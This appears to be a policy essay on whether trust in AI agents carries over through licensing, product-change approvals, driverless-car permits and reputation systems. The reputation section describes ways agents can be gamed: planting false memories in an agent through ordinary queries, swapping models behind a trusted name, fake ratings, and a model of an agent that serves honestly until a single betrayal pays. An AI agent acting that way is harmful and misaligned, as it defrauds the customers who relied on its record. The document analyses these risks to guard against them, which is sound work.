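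An AI model moved to a new company without its tools, memory and scaffold is like the analyst who moves alone to a weaker bank. To keep as much of the agent's performance as possible, the shop owner should move the whole configuration, though this will not help with the parts of the job that belong to the insurer.

### Whether experience lasts and rechecking helps

Long experience is not a reliable sign of good work. Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years in practice. Performance declined with experience on every outcome in 32 of them, and on some outcomes in 13 more. Only two found any lasting improvement. Many of the evaluations measured knowledge or compliance with current guidelines, so older doctors may have done worse because medicine had changed since they trained, not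 because they had lost skill. Most of the evaluations also compared different doctors at one time instead of following the same doctors as they aged.

Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) studied deaths among 736,537 hospital admissions of older Americans. After adjustment, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days when their doctor was under 40, against 12.1% when the doctor was 60 or over. Among doctors who treated large numbers of patients, age made no difference. This finding supports currency rules, which count recent practice, more than rules that count years.

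It is harder to show that periodic re-examination improves care. The change to time-limited certificates in 1990 allowed a natural experiment, because internists who had certified just before it never had to renew. Bradley Gray and colleagues (2014) compared about 970 internists who had certified in 1989 with about 960 who had certified in 1991. Once the renewal requirement took effect, preventable hospital admissions grew at the same rate among both groups' patients, but costs grew more slowly for patients of the doctors who had to renew, by $167 per patient per year, or 2.5%. Several of these researchers worked for the board that sells the certificates. John Hayes and colleagues (2014) studied 105 internists at four hospitals for military veterans and found no significant difference on any of ten measures of care between those who had to renew and those who did not.

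In a 2018 study, Gray and colleagues found that internists who chose to keep up their certification did better on five of six measures of care, such as regular eye tests for diabetic patients. But conscientious doctors may be more likely both to renew and to order the tests. Together, these studies suggest that the renewal requirement, in the form it took then, had at most a small effect.

Economists make the broader complaint that licensing protects licence holders. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that even doctors' licences restrict supply, and that voluntary certification would inform patients without excluding anyone from practice. A 2015 White House report found that stricter licensing was associated with higher quality in only two of twelve studies, and with higher prices in nine of eleven. Scope rules can also raise prices without clearly improving quality.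 Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that a child's routine check-up cost between 3% and 16% less where states let nurse practitioners work more independently of doctors, with no detectable change in infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

Members of licensing boards often have a stake in the boards' decisions. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board is not automatically exempt from competition law.

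Licensing can also save lives when untrained practitioners do enough harm. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied American states and cities that began licensing midwives between 1900 and 1940, and estimate that licensing cut deaths in childbirth by about 7%. The case for an entry test seems strongest where customers can't judge quality and mistakes are irreversible. A shop can correct most mistaken refunds, so a compulsory licence for refund agents would probably cost more than it saved, though the shop's owner can still borrow licensing's methods. Both conditions do hold in medicine, where there are proposals to license AI clinicians.

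### Where software differs from a licence holder

A licensing examination is short because the examiner can assume that candidates have basic abilities. It doesn't test whether a candidate surgeon can count sponges or notice that a patient has stopped breathing, because anyone who got that far almost certainly can. An AI model may pass the hard questions and still fail at something the examiner never thought to test. Llama-2, for example, solved an economics problem and then got a basic sum wrong. The general factor in benchmark scores doesn't rule out such failures, because it only ranks models against one another.

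An examination can also leave out the people an AI works with. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. On their own, three language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual methods. Users left out important details, and they didn't always follow good suggestions. Those models are now old, but a better examination score alone would not fix that kind of failure. Medical training covers this gap with years of supervised work on real patients.

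Licences also assume that the person who passed the test is the one doing the work. An operator can replace an agent's underlying model in a minute, and pilot licensing rules have no procedure for a comparable change because it can't happen to a captain. An unchanged agent with a fixed memory also doesn't forget how to process a refund during 90 idle days, as a person might. Expiry after a set period should therefore matter less for an agent than expiry whenever its configuration changes. A time limit is still useful because fraud and company policy change even when the agent doesn't. After years without changes, an agent would be out of date, much like the older doctors in Choudhry's review, who may still have been practising medicine as they first learned it.

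If 100 pilots each need 25 supervised hours, the airline must supply 2,500 hours, whereas 100 identical copies of an AI agent could share the evidence from one trial. The copies would also share the same weaknesses. If each newly qualified pilot had a 1% chance of mishandling some rare emergency, about one of the 100 would mishandle it. With identical agents, there might instead be a 1% chance that all 100 would fail.

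Discipline works on people partly through fear. Misconduct doesn't pay if

gain from misconduct < chance of losing the licence × value of the licence

Suppose a surgeon could earn an extra $5,000 from an unnecessary operation but would lose $3 million in future income if the board revoked her licence. She has a financial reason to refrain if the chance of losing it is above one in 600. An AI agent has no livelihood to lose, so the threat can work only on its operator. If the operator could save $5,000 by ignoring a fault but risked losing a $60,000 contract, the chance of losing it would have to be above one in 12 to deter the operator. A penalty on the operator also deters only what the operator can foresee and prevent, and an operator controls an agent less directly than a surgeon controls her own hands.

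Software is easier to retest than a pilot. Regulators settle for three landings and an annual check because pilots' time, examiners' time and simulators are expensive. An agent can repeat a test case thousands of times overnight. After 3,000 clean simulated landings, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.1%, compared with 63% after three, at least for landings like those in the simulator. The shop owner could rerun her staged trials every week for less than one pilot's check costs. She would still need a clerk to watch the first real insurance claims, because the trials cover only situations somebody has thought to stage.

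## How product approvals handle changes and new conditions of use

Regulators approve the design of an aircraft or a medical device, and the manufacturer may then sell thousands of copies. In this respect, an AI agent is more like a product than a licensed pilot. When a manufacturer alters an approved product or wants it used in a new setting, someone has to decide how much of the old approval still counts.

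### Aircraft that inherit an approval

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can often amend the existing certificate instead of applying for a new one. Under the changed-product rule, set out in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, it must show that the change and every area it affects meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies. It may rely on older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that an area is unaffected, or that meeting the newer rule would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

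If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost everything about an aircraft, eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the manufacturer to apply for a new type certificate. The *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), from an industry-led committee advising the FAA, explains that the whole aircraft must then meet current rules.

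The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA certified in 1967. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing listed 201 differences from the previous model, and the FAA ruled in 2012 that the MAX was a significant change. Boeing therefore had to meet current rules unless it qualified for an exception. After the crashes, the FAA's website nevertheless described the changes as minor.

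One exception was for crew warnings. Since 1982 new airliners have commonly had a display that helps pilots decide which of several faults to deal with first. Boeing wanted to keep the older 737 alerts, partly because a new system would have required more pilot training. In 2012 a Boeing employee proposed arguing that compliance was "impractical" because its cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA eventually accepted that argument. Some experts think the display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

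After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had certified the flight controls. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule but that the rule was inadequate. MCAS, the new software that could push the nose down, relied on sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The rule did not call for a new assessment of these sensors because they were the same as on the previous model and the changes did not affect them. But an error in their readings could now move the aircraft's tail surfaces, and both crashes appear to have involved an interaction between the sensors and MCAS. JATR recommended that the FAA examine areas "affecting a change" as well as those affected by one.

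The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose the courier's damage reports are wrong for one parcel in 200. The current agent treats a report as one clue among several, but a new model pays whenever the courier reports damage. The reports would be no worse than before, but every mistake would now cost the shop money. The owner would miss this if she tested the new model only on parcels with accurate reports.

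Boeing also reused assumptions from earlier aircraft. It assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. In that time the software would move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, by slightly over one degree. The assumption was based on FAA guidance written for test pilots who know what failure to expect, and JATR found no studies supporting that guidance. The House Transportation Committee reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic".

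Assessing each change separately makes such problems hard to see. Even if changes interact only in pairs, 201 changes create 20,100 possible interactions. JATR found that Boeing mostly analysed risks and failures for individual changes and subsystems rather than for the whole aircraft.

It is less clear that a new type certificate would have prevented the crashes. A special committee appointed by the US transport secretary asked experts whether one would have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and each said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the MAX would then have needed modern crew alerts. A new certificate would have ended the exception for the alerts, but the FAA could still have overlooked MCAS, since Boeing gave information about it piecemeal to separate groups of officials.

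Congress has since ordered reforms, according to *Changed Product Rule Information* (2024), a US government paper for an international aviation committee. A 2020 law directed the FAA to consider a time limit after which nobody may amend a type certificate. A 2024 law directed it to write a rule requiring public notice before it grants an "impractical" exception for a significant change.

The FAA's advisory committee has proposed a stricter way to decide what a change affects. Its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) would have manufacturers classify every part and function as directly affected, indirectly affected, undetermined or unaffected. The manufacturer could move an undetermined item to "unaffected" only by showing that conditions there had not changed. Otherwise the item would count as affected and need a new demonstration of compliance. Old test data could sometimes supply that demonstration,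 but it would not make the item "unaffected".

The advisory committee (the CPR ARC) and an international group of regulators disagree about whether a newer safety rule should itself count towards classifying a change as significant. The regulators think it should, because a new rule may show that the assumptions behind the original approval were wrong. The committee replies that this would lead to inconsistent decisions and could make safety improvements to old aircraft too expensive. The concern about expense is reasonable, though the committee's industry members would also save money if the committee prevailed.

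### Medical devices approved by resemblance

Most medical devices that need US government review before sale go through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety. Most applicants don't need a clinical trial.

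A predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling an earlier device, and the chain can run back to devices sold before the modern law took effect in 1976. The FDA never tested many of those older devices for safety. The US Supreme Court said in 1996 that the process is concerned with equivalence, not safety. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee recommended replacing it.

Small losses of quality can add up along such a chain. Suppose a device fails in 1% of patients, and each successor can have a failure rate one-tenth higher without anyone noticing the difference. After ten generations, the rate would be

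1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%

Every device in the chain would be nearly equivalent to the one before it, but the last would fail more than twice as often as the first.

The best-known case is the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball and a metal socket. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 after British data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg (2013) traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy did not have to test this combination of parts in a clinical trial before selling it.

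Defects may also persist from a predicate to the devices cleared by comparison with it. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 156 cleared devices that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. About 44% had a predicate with a recall of the same class. Devices with such a predicate were about six times as likely to have a serious recall themselves as similar devices without one. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, and matching may not have fully removed that difference. A manufacturer may still generally cite a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it.

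An AI device can have a predicate that contains no AI. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices they studied descended directly from a device without AI. An image viewer and a program that marks suspected tumours can both help a radiologist read scans, but years of safe use of the viewer show little about how often the program will miss a tumour.

Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024, most of them through 510(k). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Recalls were more frequent among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. These figures support asking for results from a new device's own patients, though they don't prove that reliance on predicates caused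 the faults.

When a manufacturer changes a device it already sells, it first decides for itself whether the change requires a new submission to the FDA. It must submit one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. If the manufacturer concludes that neither applies, it records its reasons and keeps selling the device. The FDA may not see those reasons until a later inspection.

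### Changes agreed in advance

These rules are awkward for software that improves every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts for an AI device's plan. The shop's owner could write a similar plan before replacing her agent's model.

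| Part of the plan | What a device manufacturer describes | What the shop owner could write |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | A newer model from the same supplier, with the same tools, refund policy and payment limit |
| Methods | How it will develop, test and introduce them | Rerun the 2,000 refunds and 900 staged trials, then run both versions side by side on disputes |
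| Impact assessment | The likely effects of the changes | Which errors would cost most, and which refunds the clerks no longer check |

FDA guidance from December 2024 divides the methods for AI devices into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. FDA slides on plans for devices in general add that the manufacturer should set the acceptance criteria in advance, as the shop owner would before her trial of insurance claims. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the FDA wants plans to include only a few specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, so a plan to "improve the model as needed" would presumably be rejected.

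In 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. This was an early example of the FDA reviewing a plan for future changes to a product's algorithms along with the original product.

A change control plan works only for foreseen changes, and its tests can still miss new failures. For a device cleared through 510(k), the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* requires that the device be safe and effective without the change and remain substantially equivalent to its predicate with it. Neither condition requires a comparison between the new version and the one doctors are using now. A new version could find more tumours overall but miss some that the old version found, and the plan's tests would catch this only if its acceptance criteria limited such negative flips.

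The law does stop the plans from lengthening chains of predicates. Under another provision of the U.S. Code, only the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved can be a predicate, not a version changed under a plan. An owner could follow the same rule by comparing each new version of her agent with the last version she tested fully, as well as with the one it replaces.

### The EU's rules for modified AI

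The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system and repeat it after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count as substantial.

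A customer also takes on these duties if it substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, because the Act then treats it as the provider. The Act lists setting the price of a person's health insurance as a high-risk use, but not deciding claims for broken vases. If the shop owner moved her refund agent from those claims to insurance pricing, its supplier's assessment would not cover her.

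Certificates from outside assessors expire after at most four years for AI in the Act's listed uses and five for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An assessor can extend them after a reassessment. But the Act lets providers of most listed systems, including those for hiring and credit, assess the systems themselves, so those systems have no outside certificate to expire.

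These rules have not yet had a real test. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to avoid improving a mediocre system, much as an expensive rule for changed aircraft might discourage improvements.

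### Permission to drive in particular conditions

Driverless-car permits limit where and when a system may drive. In California, a company applying to the Department of Motor Vehicles must define its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they can drive themselves. These include the types of road, the area, speeds, weather and time of day. The cars must be unable to drive themselves outside those conditions, and the company needs approval before it expands the domain. In November 2025 the department approved a much larger area for Waymo, including more of the San Francisco Bay Area and Southern California.

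Other states have required less. Texas required no comparable permit when Waymo began carrying passengers in Austin in March 2025, though it passed a law that year to introduce one. Car makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal road-safety regulator can demand a recall if it later finds a defect.

Waymo began operating cars without human drivers in Miami in November 2025 and said Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando would follow. It says it compares its driving in each new city with an established baseline and looks for local differences. This is a sensible way to use an old record because it tests whether the record predicts performance in the new city. But outside states with strict permit rules, the company itself largely decides when it has tested enough.

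Overall, Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the company estimates for human drivers. Yet in 2025 they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed one case. By late November the Austin school district had counted 19 since the start of its school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Nobody had been hurt by December, when Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars.

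A record of crashes could hardly have revealed this fault. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, drives past it illegally one time in 20, and hits a child in one of every 10,000 illegal passes. The expected number of children hit over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would be

271.3 million × (1/10,000) × (1/20) × (1/10,000) ≈ 0.14

Waymo's cars would have broken the law by passing stopped school buses about 1,360 times, probably without injuring anyone. Human drivers also do this, tens of millions of times a year according to a survey of American bus drivers, so the fault doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than people. But a permit for a city's streets can clearly cover situations in which nobody has established how the car behaves. A permit can easily limit where, how fast and in what weather a car drives, but a school bus can stop on almost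 any street the permit allows.

Permits also depend on what companies tell regulators. In October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report.

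### Who has to show that a change is harmless

All four systems formally put much of the burden on the manufacturer. In practice, it also matters who decides that a change needs examining and what happens when its effects are unclear.

| Kind of approval | What the manufacturer must show | Who first decides whether a change needs examining | If the effect is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended aircraft certificate | The change and the areas it affects meet the applicable rules | The manufacturer proposes and the FAA decides | Nothing settles it now, but the 2026 proposal would count the area as affected |
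| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to its predicate | The manufacturer, for a device it already sells | The manufacturer uses its own judgement, which the FDA may review later |
| Change control plan | The change passes tests that the FDA has reviewed | The manufacturer checks whether the plan covers it | The ordinary rules for changes apply |
| California driverless permit | The cars can operate safely in the proposed domain | The department, if the company wants a larger domain | The department can refuse to enlarge the domain |

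The manufacturer has the most freedom when it can classify a change as harmless without asking anyone, but it also knows the product best, so regulators can't simply exclude it from the decision. Change control plans handle this problem best, because the manufacturer has to commit to a test before it knows the result. They are least useful when a product moves to conditions the manufacturer didn't foresee.

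The 2026 aircraft proposal has a good rule for those cases, which is to treat anything that may be affected as affected. If the shop replaced its agent's model, the agent's refund decisions, messages to customers, and use of old notes and courier reports would all be affected. A payment limit enforced by separate software could count as unaffected once somebody had confirmed that the new model can't bypass it. This rule is expensive for aircraft, where a single question may require new flight tests. A refund agent is much cheaper to retest, so its owner has less reason to accept a supplier's assurance that an update changes nothing important.

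## What a reputation attaches to when agents can be copied and altered

A shop owner can test her own agent on past refund requests, but when a stranger offers her another agent, she may have only its name and rating to judge it by. Suppose a supplier advertises a refund agent with 10,000 completed jobs and an average rating of 98 out of 100. The supplier may have changed the agent's model since those jobs, or several different agents may have done them under one name. Some of the high ratings may also be from fake customers.

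### Why a name has to cost something

Strangers can learn from a reputation how someone has behaved, and the risk of losing it gives that person a reason to behave well. Hu and colleagues argue that today's agents can't hold a reputation. They list eight conditions for reputation to work, which come down to four: the name has to last, the behaviour behind it has to stay much the same, people have to observe and record that behaviour, and losing the name has to harm its holder.

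The records don't have to reach everybody. Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund about communities where people help strangers in order to earn a good name. Such cooperation can last only if

chance of knowing a stranger's reputation > cost of helping / benefit of being helped

If helping costs $2 and is worth $10 to the recipient, people need to know the reputations of more than a fifth of the strangers they meet.

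Losing a name doesn't hurt much when new names are free. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players repeatedly meet strangers and either cooperate or cheat, and a cheat can return under a new name at no cost. If everybody treated newcomers as well as established players, cheats would lose nothing by renaming themselves. Cheating fails to pay only if

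one-off gain from cheating ≤ value of an established name − value of a new name

A player who could gain $50 by cheating must therefore expect to be at least $50 worse off as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick found that a lot of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. They also proved that no other stable arrangement can do much better when players sometimes make mistakes. At one point, Hu and colleagues overstate this result as a proof that cooperation collapses when names are free. Cooperation continues, although honest newcomers are treated poorly too.

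Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to spare newcomers from distrust. One is an entry fee, which makes newcomers safer to trust but excludes anyone who would earn too little to justify paying it. The other is for an authority to give each person one free name that they can't replace, with encryption to keep them anonymous. For AI agents, the authority would have to give these names to operators, because an operator can copy a program any number of times.

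### What the identity proposals connect

Several proposals would give agents names, but the names refer to different things. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for instances, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up who deployed it, any incidents involving it, and any certificates it held. If a courier company ran 500 copies of an agent and one began sending false delivery reports, a shop that received them could report that copy. But an instance may exist for only a few minutes, too short a time to build much of a record.

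In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, which connects an agent to the person it acts for. It extends the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The user signs a digital token that names the agent and limits what it may do, and other parties can check the signature. For example, an insurer's software could confirm that a shop owner had authorised an agent to file claims but not to change her bank details. The signature shows who authorised the agent, but it is no evidence that the agent is good at filing claims.

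ERC-8004 is a technical standard that connects an agent's name to a digital wallet through public registries on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). The identity registry issues each agent a numbered token that points to a description of its services. The reputation registry stores ratings under that number, and a third registry is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work. Whoever holds the token controls the identity and can transfer it to somebody else, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation without earning it.

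### A public registry in practice

ERC-8004 opened on Ethereum in January 2026, so there is now some evidence of how people use it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. The third registry was not yet running on any of these blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
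|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers that the researchers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
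| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. The ratings also measured different things, because the standard lets reviewers enter almost any number under any label. Some reviewers scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, while hundreds of entries on Base recorded revenue.

With so few limits, one rating can move an average anywhere. To bring an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a chosen target, an attacker enters

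(n + 1) × target − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the median agent would still need only one more perfect score to reach an average of 90, because most agents have so few ratings.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, which ignores extreme values. That helps only if fake reviewers are expensive. An attacker could outvote all 1,552 ratings with 1,553 new ones for about $4.20 at Base's prices. So they also recommend requiring proof of a real transaction, and making influence more expensive when more money depends on the score.

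The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. The researchers looked for such wallets by tracing where each reviewer's first money came from and flagging groups with a common source. This is indirect evidence, since strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange can also share a source. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of them then did nothing more.

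Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Coordinated reviewers may therefore be lowering some scores, intentionally or not.

The standard's designers warned about fake reviewers and expected separate services to filter the ratings, rather than users to rely on the raw average. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful reputation formula can resist fake identities if it treats all participants alike, which is a reason to filter by reviewer. A formula can avoid this problem by starting from participants the user already trusts. The shop owner could count only ratings from shops she knows, though there might be none.

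Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of agents that declare registrations on more than one blockchain, which directly tests whether a reputation in one place predicts a reputation in another. The correlation was 0.05 for 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero. Nearly all of the 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

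These correlations are better evidence about the ratings than about the agents, because scores that barely vary can't predict much and nobody verifies that two registrations belong to the same agent. They still undermine simply carrying a score from one blockchain to another. Xiong and colleagues argue that scores should become portable only after each blockchain has reliable ratings and there is a way to prove that two registrations belong to the same agent. Otherwise, manipulation would spread from the weakest registry to the rest. If Ethereum accepted ratings from Base, an attacker could buy them on Base for about a twentieth of the Ethereum price.

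### When one betrayal pays

Even an honest record can lose its value when the stakes rise. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either keep serving its customers honestly or rob them once and start again. They describe its reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is how good its ratings are, and the maturity is how much recent evidence supports them. Both bring in business, and each matters more when the other is high. In their numerical examples,

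business = √(level × maturity)

An agent with perfect ratings but only a quarter of the maximum maturity would attract half of the maximum business.

An honest agent earns a fee on this business in every period. A dishonest one takes a share of the money that customers have entrusted to it, then pays the cost of re-entering the market and has to rebuild its reputation. The choice is easiest to calculate when each job barely changes the reputation and a new name attracts almost no business:

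value of staying honest ≈ (f − a × s) × v / (1 − β)

value of betraying ≈ (θ − s) × v − reset cost

Here v is the business per period in dollars, f is the fee on each dollar of business, and θ is the share that the agent could steal. The agent must post a deposit of s per dollar of business, which it loses if it cheats, and a is the cost of keeping each dollar of the deposit locked up. The agent values income in the next period β times as much as income in this one.

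In one of the paper's settings, the fee is 6%, the stealable share is 70% and β is 0.9, which makes all future fees worth ten periods' income. Suppose each period is a month and a new start costs $500. The table compares the two choices, with and without a 10% deposit that costs 3% a month to keep locked up.

| Monthly business | Stay honest, no deposit | Betray, no deposit | Stay honest, 10% deposit | Betray, 10% deposit |
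|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $200 | $570 | $100 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,500 | $5,700 | $5,500 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $69,500 | $57,000 | $59,500 |

Without a deposit, betrayal becomes profitable at $5,000 a month. An agent could handle $1,000 a month honestly for years, then have good reason to steal once someone gave it $10,000 a month. Its record would be genuine but would not include any situation in which betrayal was profitable. The shop owner's plan to raise the refund limit a hundredfold could take a supplier's agent past such a threshold.

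The 10% deposit makes honesty the better choice at $10,000 but not at $100,000. The cost of a new name is fixed, so it deters cheating less as the business grows, and the deposit has to provide more of the deterrent. In this example, a deposit of about 14.3% would be enough at any size.

More reputation doesn't always increase the temptation. If β were 0.95, future fees would be worth twenty months' income, or $1.20 for every dollar of monthly business. That is more than the 70 cents the agent could steal, so a bigger business would give it a stronger reason to stay honest. Without a deposit, and under the same simplifications, temptation grows with reputation only when

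θ × (1 − β) > f

Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that always stay honest, a larger deposit never increases the effort they put into quality and may reduce it, because it makes future business less profitable. Their model also supports making a cheat start again from nothing, because a cheat that can keep its old name and most of its record loses less by cheating.

The numbers are illustrative, and an AI agent may not calculate its advantage this way, but the company that runs it may. Software also makes the scheme faster, because an agent can complete thousands of small jobs in hours to build a record for one large fraud. Hu and colleagues call this "speed washing". Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A buyer can guard against both by asking how large the past jobs were and ignoring those much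 smaller than her own.

### Reputation by topic

A single score also doesn't show what kind of work an agent did. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) replaces the score with a vector of 384 numbers. Language software uses such vectors, called embeddings, to represent meaning, so texts about similar subjects have similar vectors. The direction of an agent's vector shows which subjects it has a reputation in, and the vector's magnitude shows how strong that reputation is.

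The method adapts PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. In TrustFlow, an agent gains reputation when other agents use it, especially if they pay. In one version, the reputation that passes from one agent to another is

max(0, R · e) × e

where R is the first agent's reputation, e represents the subject of their dealings, and the dot measures how far the two point in the same direction. Suppose there were only two subjects, refunds and insurance, and an agent had a reputation of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If it used another agent for refunds, it would pass on 0.9 in refunds and nothing in insurance. If it used the other agent for insurance, it would pass on only 0.1. The software repeats this across all the agents, with some weight for their own descriptions and for outside evidence, until the vectors settle.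 A buyer's request becomes a vector too, and the software ranks agents by how well theirs match it.

Seliuchenko tested the method on 50 agents in eight fields. For ten requests, 78% of the top five results came from the right field. Four kinds of attack with fake or colluding agents lowered this by at most four percentage points, or two of the 50 results. But this measure counts any agent from the right field as a success, even a dishonest one ranked first. A better sign is that the malicious agents ranked in the bottom 30%. Still, the test is too small to show that the method would resist a determined attacker.

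However, similar subjects don't always require the same skills. Like the people in Soh and colleagues' experiment, the software could extend an agent's good reputation for handling refunds to insurance because the two subjects seem similar, even if the agent had never read a policy.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a portfolio of signed credentials instead of a score. Each credential would cover a particular skill, such as translating legal documents, and be signed by whoever vouched for it. For example, a shop could sign one stating that an agent had decided 100 disputed refunds of up to $50 and made five errors. An insurer could then ignore the credential, give it partial weight, or call the shop. This suits trust transfer better than a vector does, because the buyer can see the evidence and judge its relevance. It also depends less on anonymous reviewers, provided that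 buyers recognise the issuers. But nobody has to issue a credential for bad work, so an agent could show five good credentials and leave out twenty poor ones.

### A good name on a different agent

All these systems depend on the agent behind a name still being the one that earned its reputation. Hu and colleagues argue that this is often not the case. They distinguish the container, which is the registered name, account or wallet, from the configuration behind it. Identity systems check the container, but the operator can change the configuration without anyone noticing. Supporters of agent IDs have compared them to aircraft registration numbers. Hu and colleagues reply that an airframe is physically stable and modifying it requires new approval, whereas software can change silently.

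They describe three ways to exploit this gap. An operator can build a reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one under the same name. It can abandon a name with bad ratings and start again. Or somebody can imitate a trusted agent by studying its answers, then alter the copy and profit from the resemblance. An outsider can also take over a trusted agent without changing its name. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%.

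Hu and colleagues also doubt that a bad reputation can teach an agent anything. A model's internal values stay fixed while it is in use, so it doesn't learn from a penalty as a person would. An operator could put a note in its memory saying that it had been punished, and it might express regret, but the effect would disappear if the note were deleted. They compare agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, who have several distinct identities in one body. Courts have never settled how to hold such a person responsible for what one identity did, and an agent doesn't even have a single body. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents and that people should instead rely on constant monitoring and limits set in advance.

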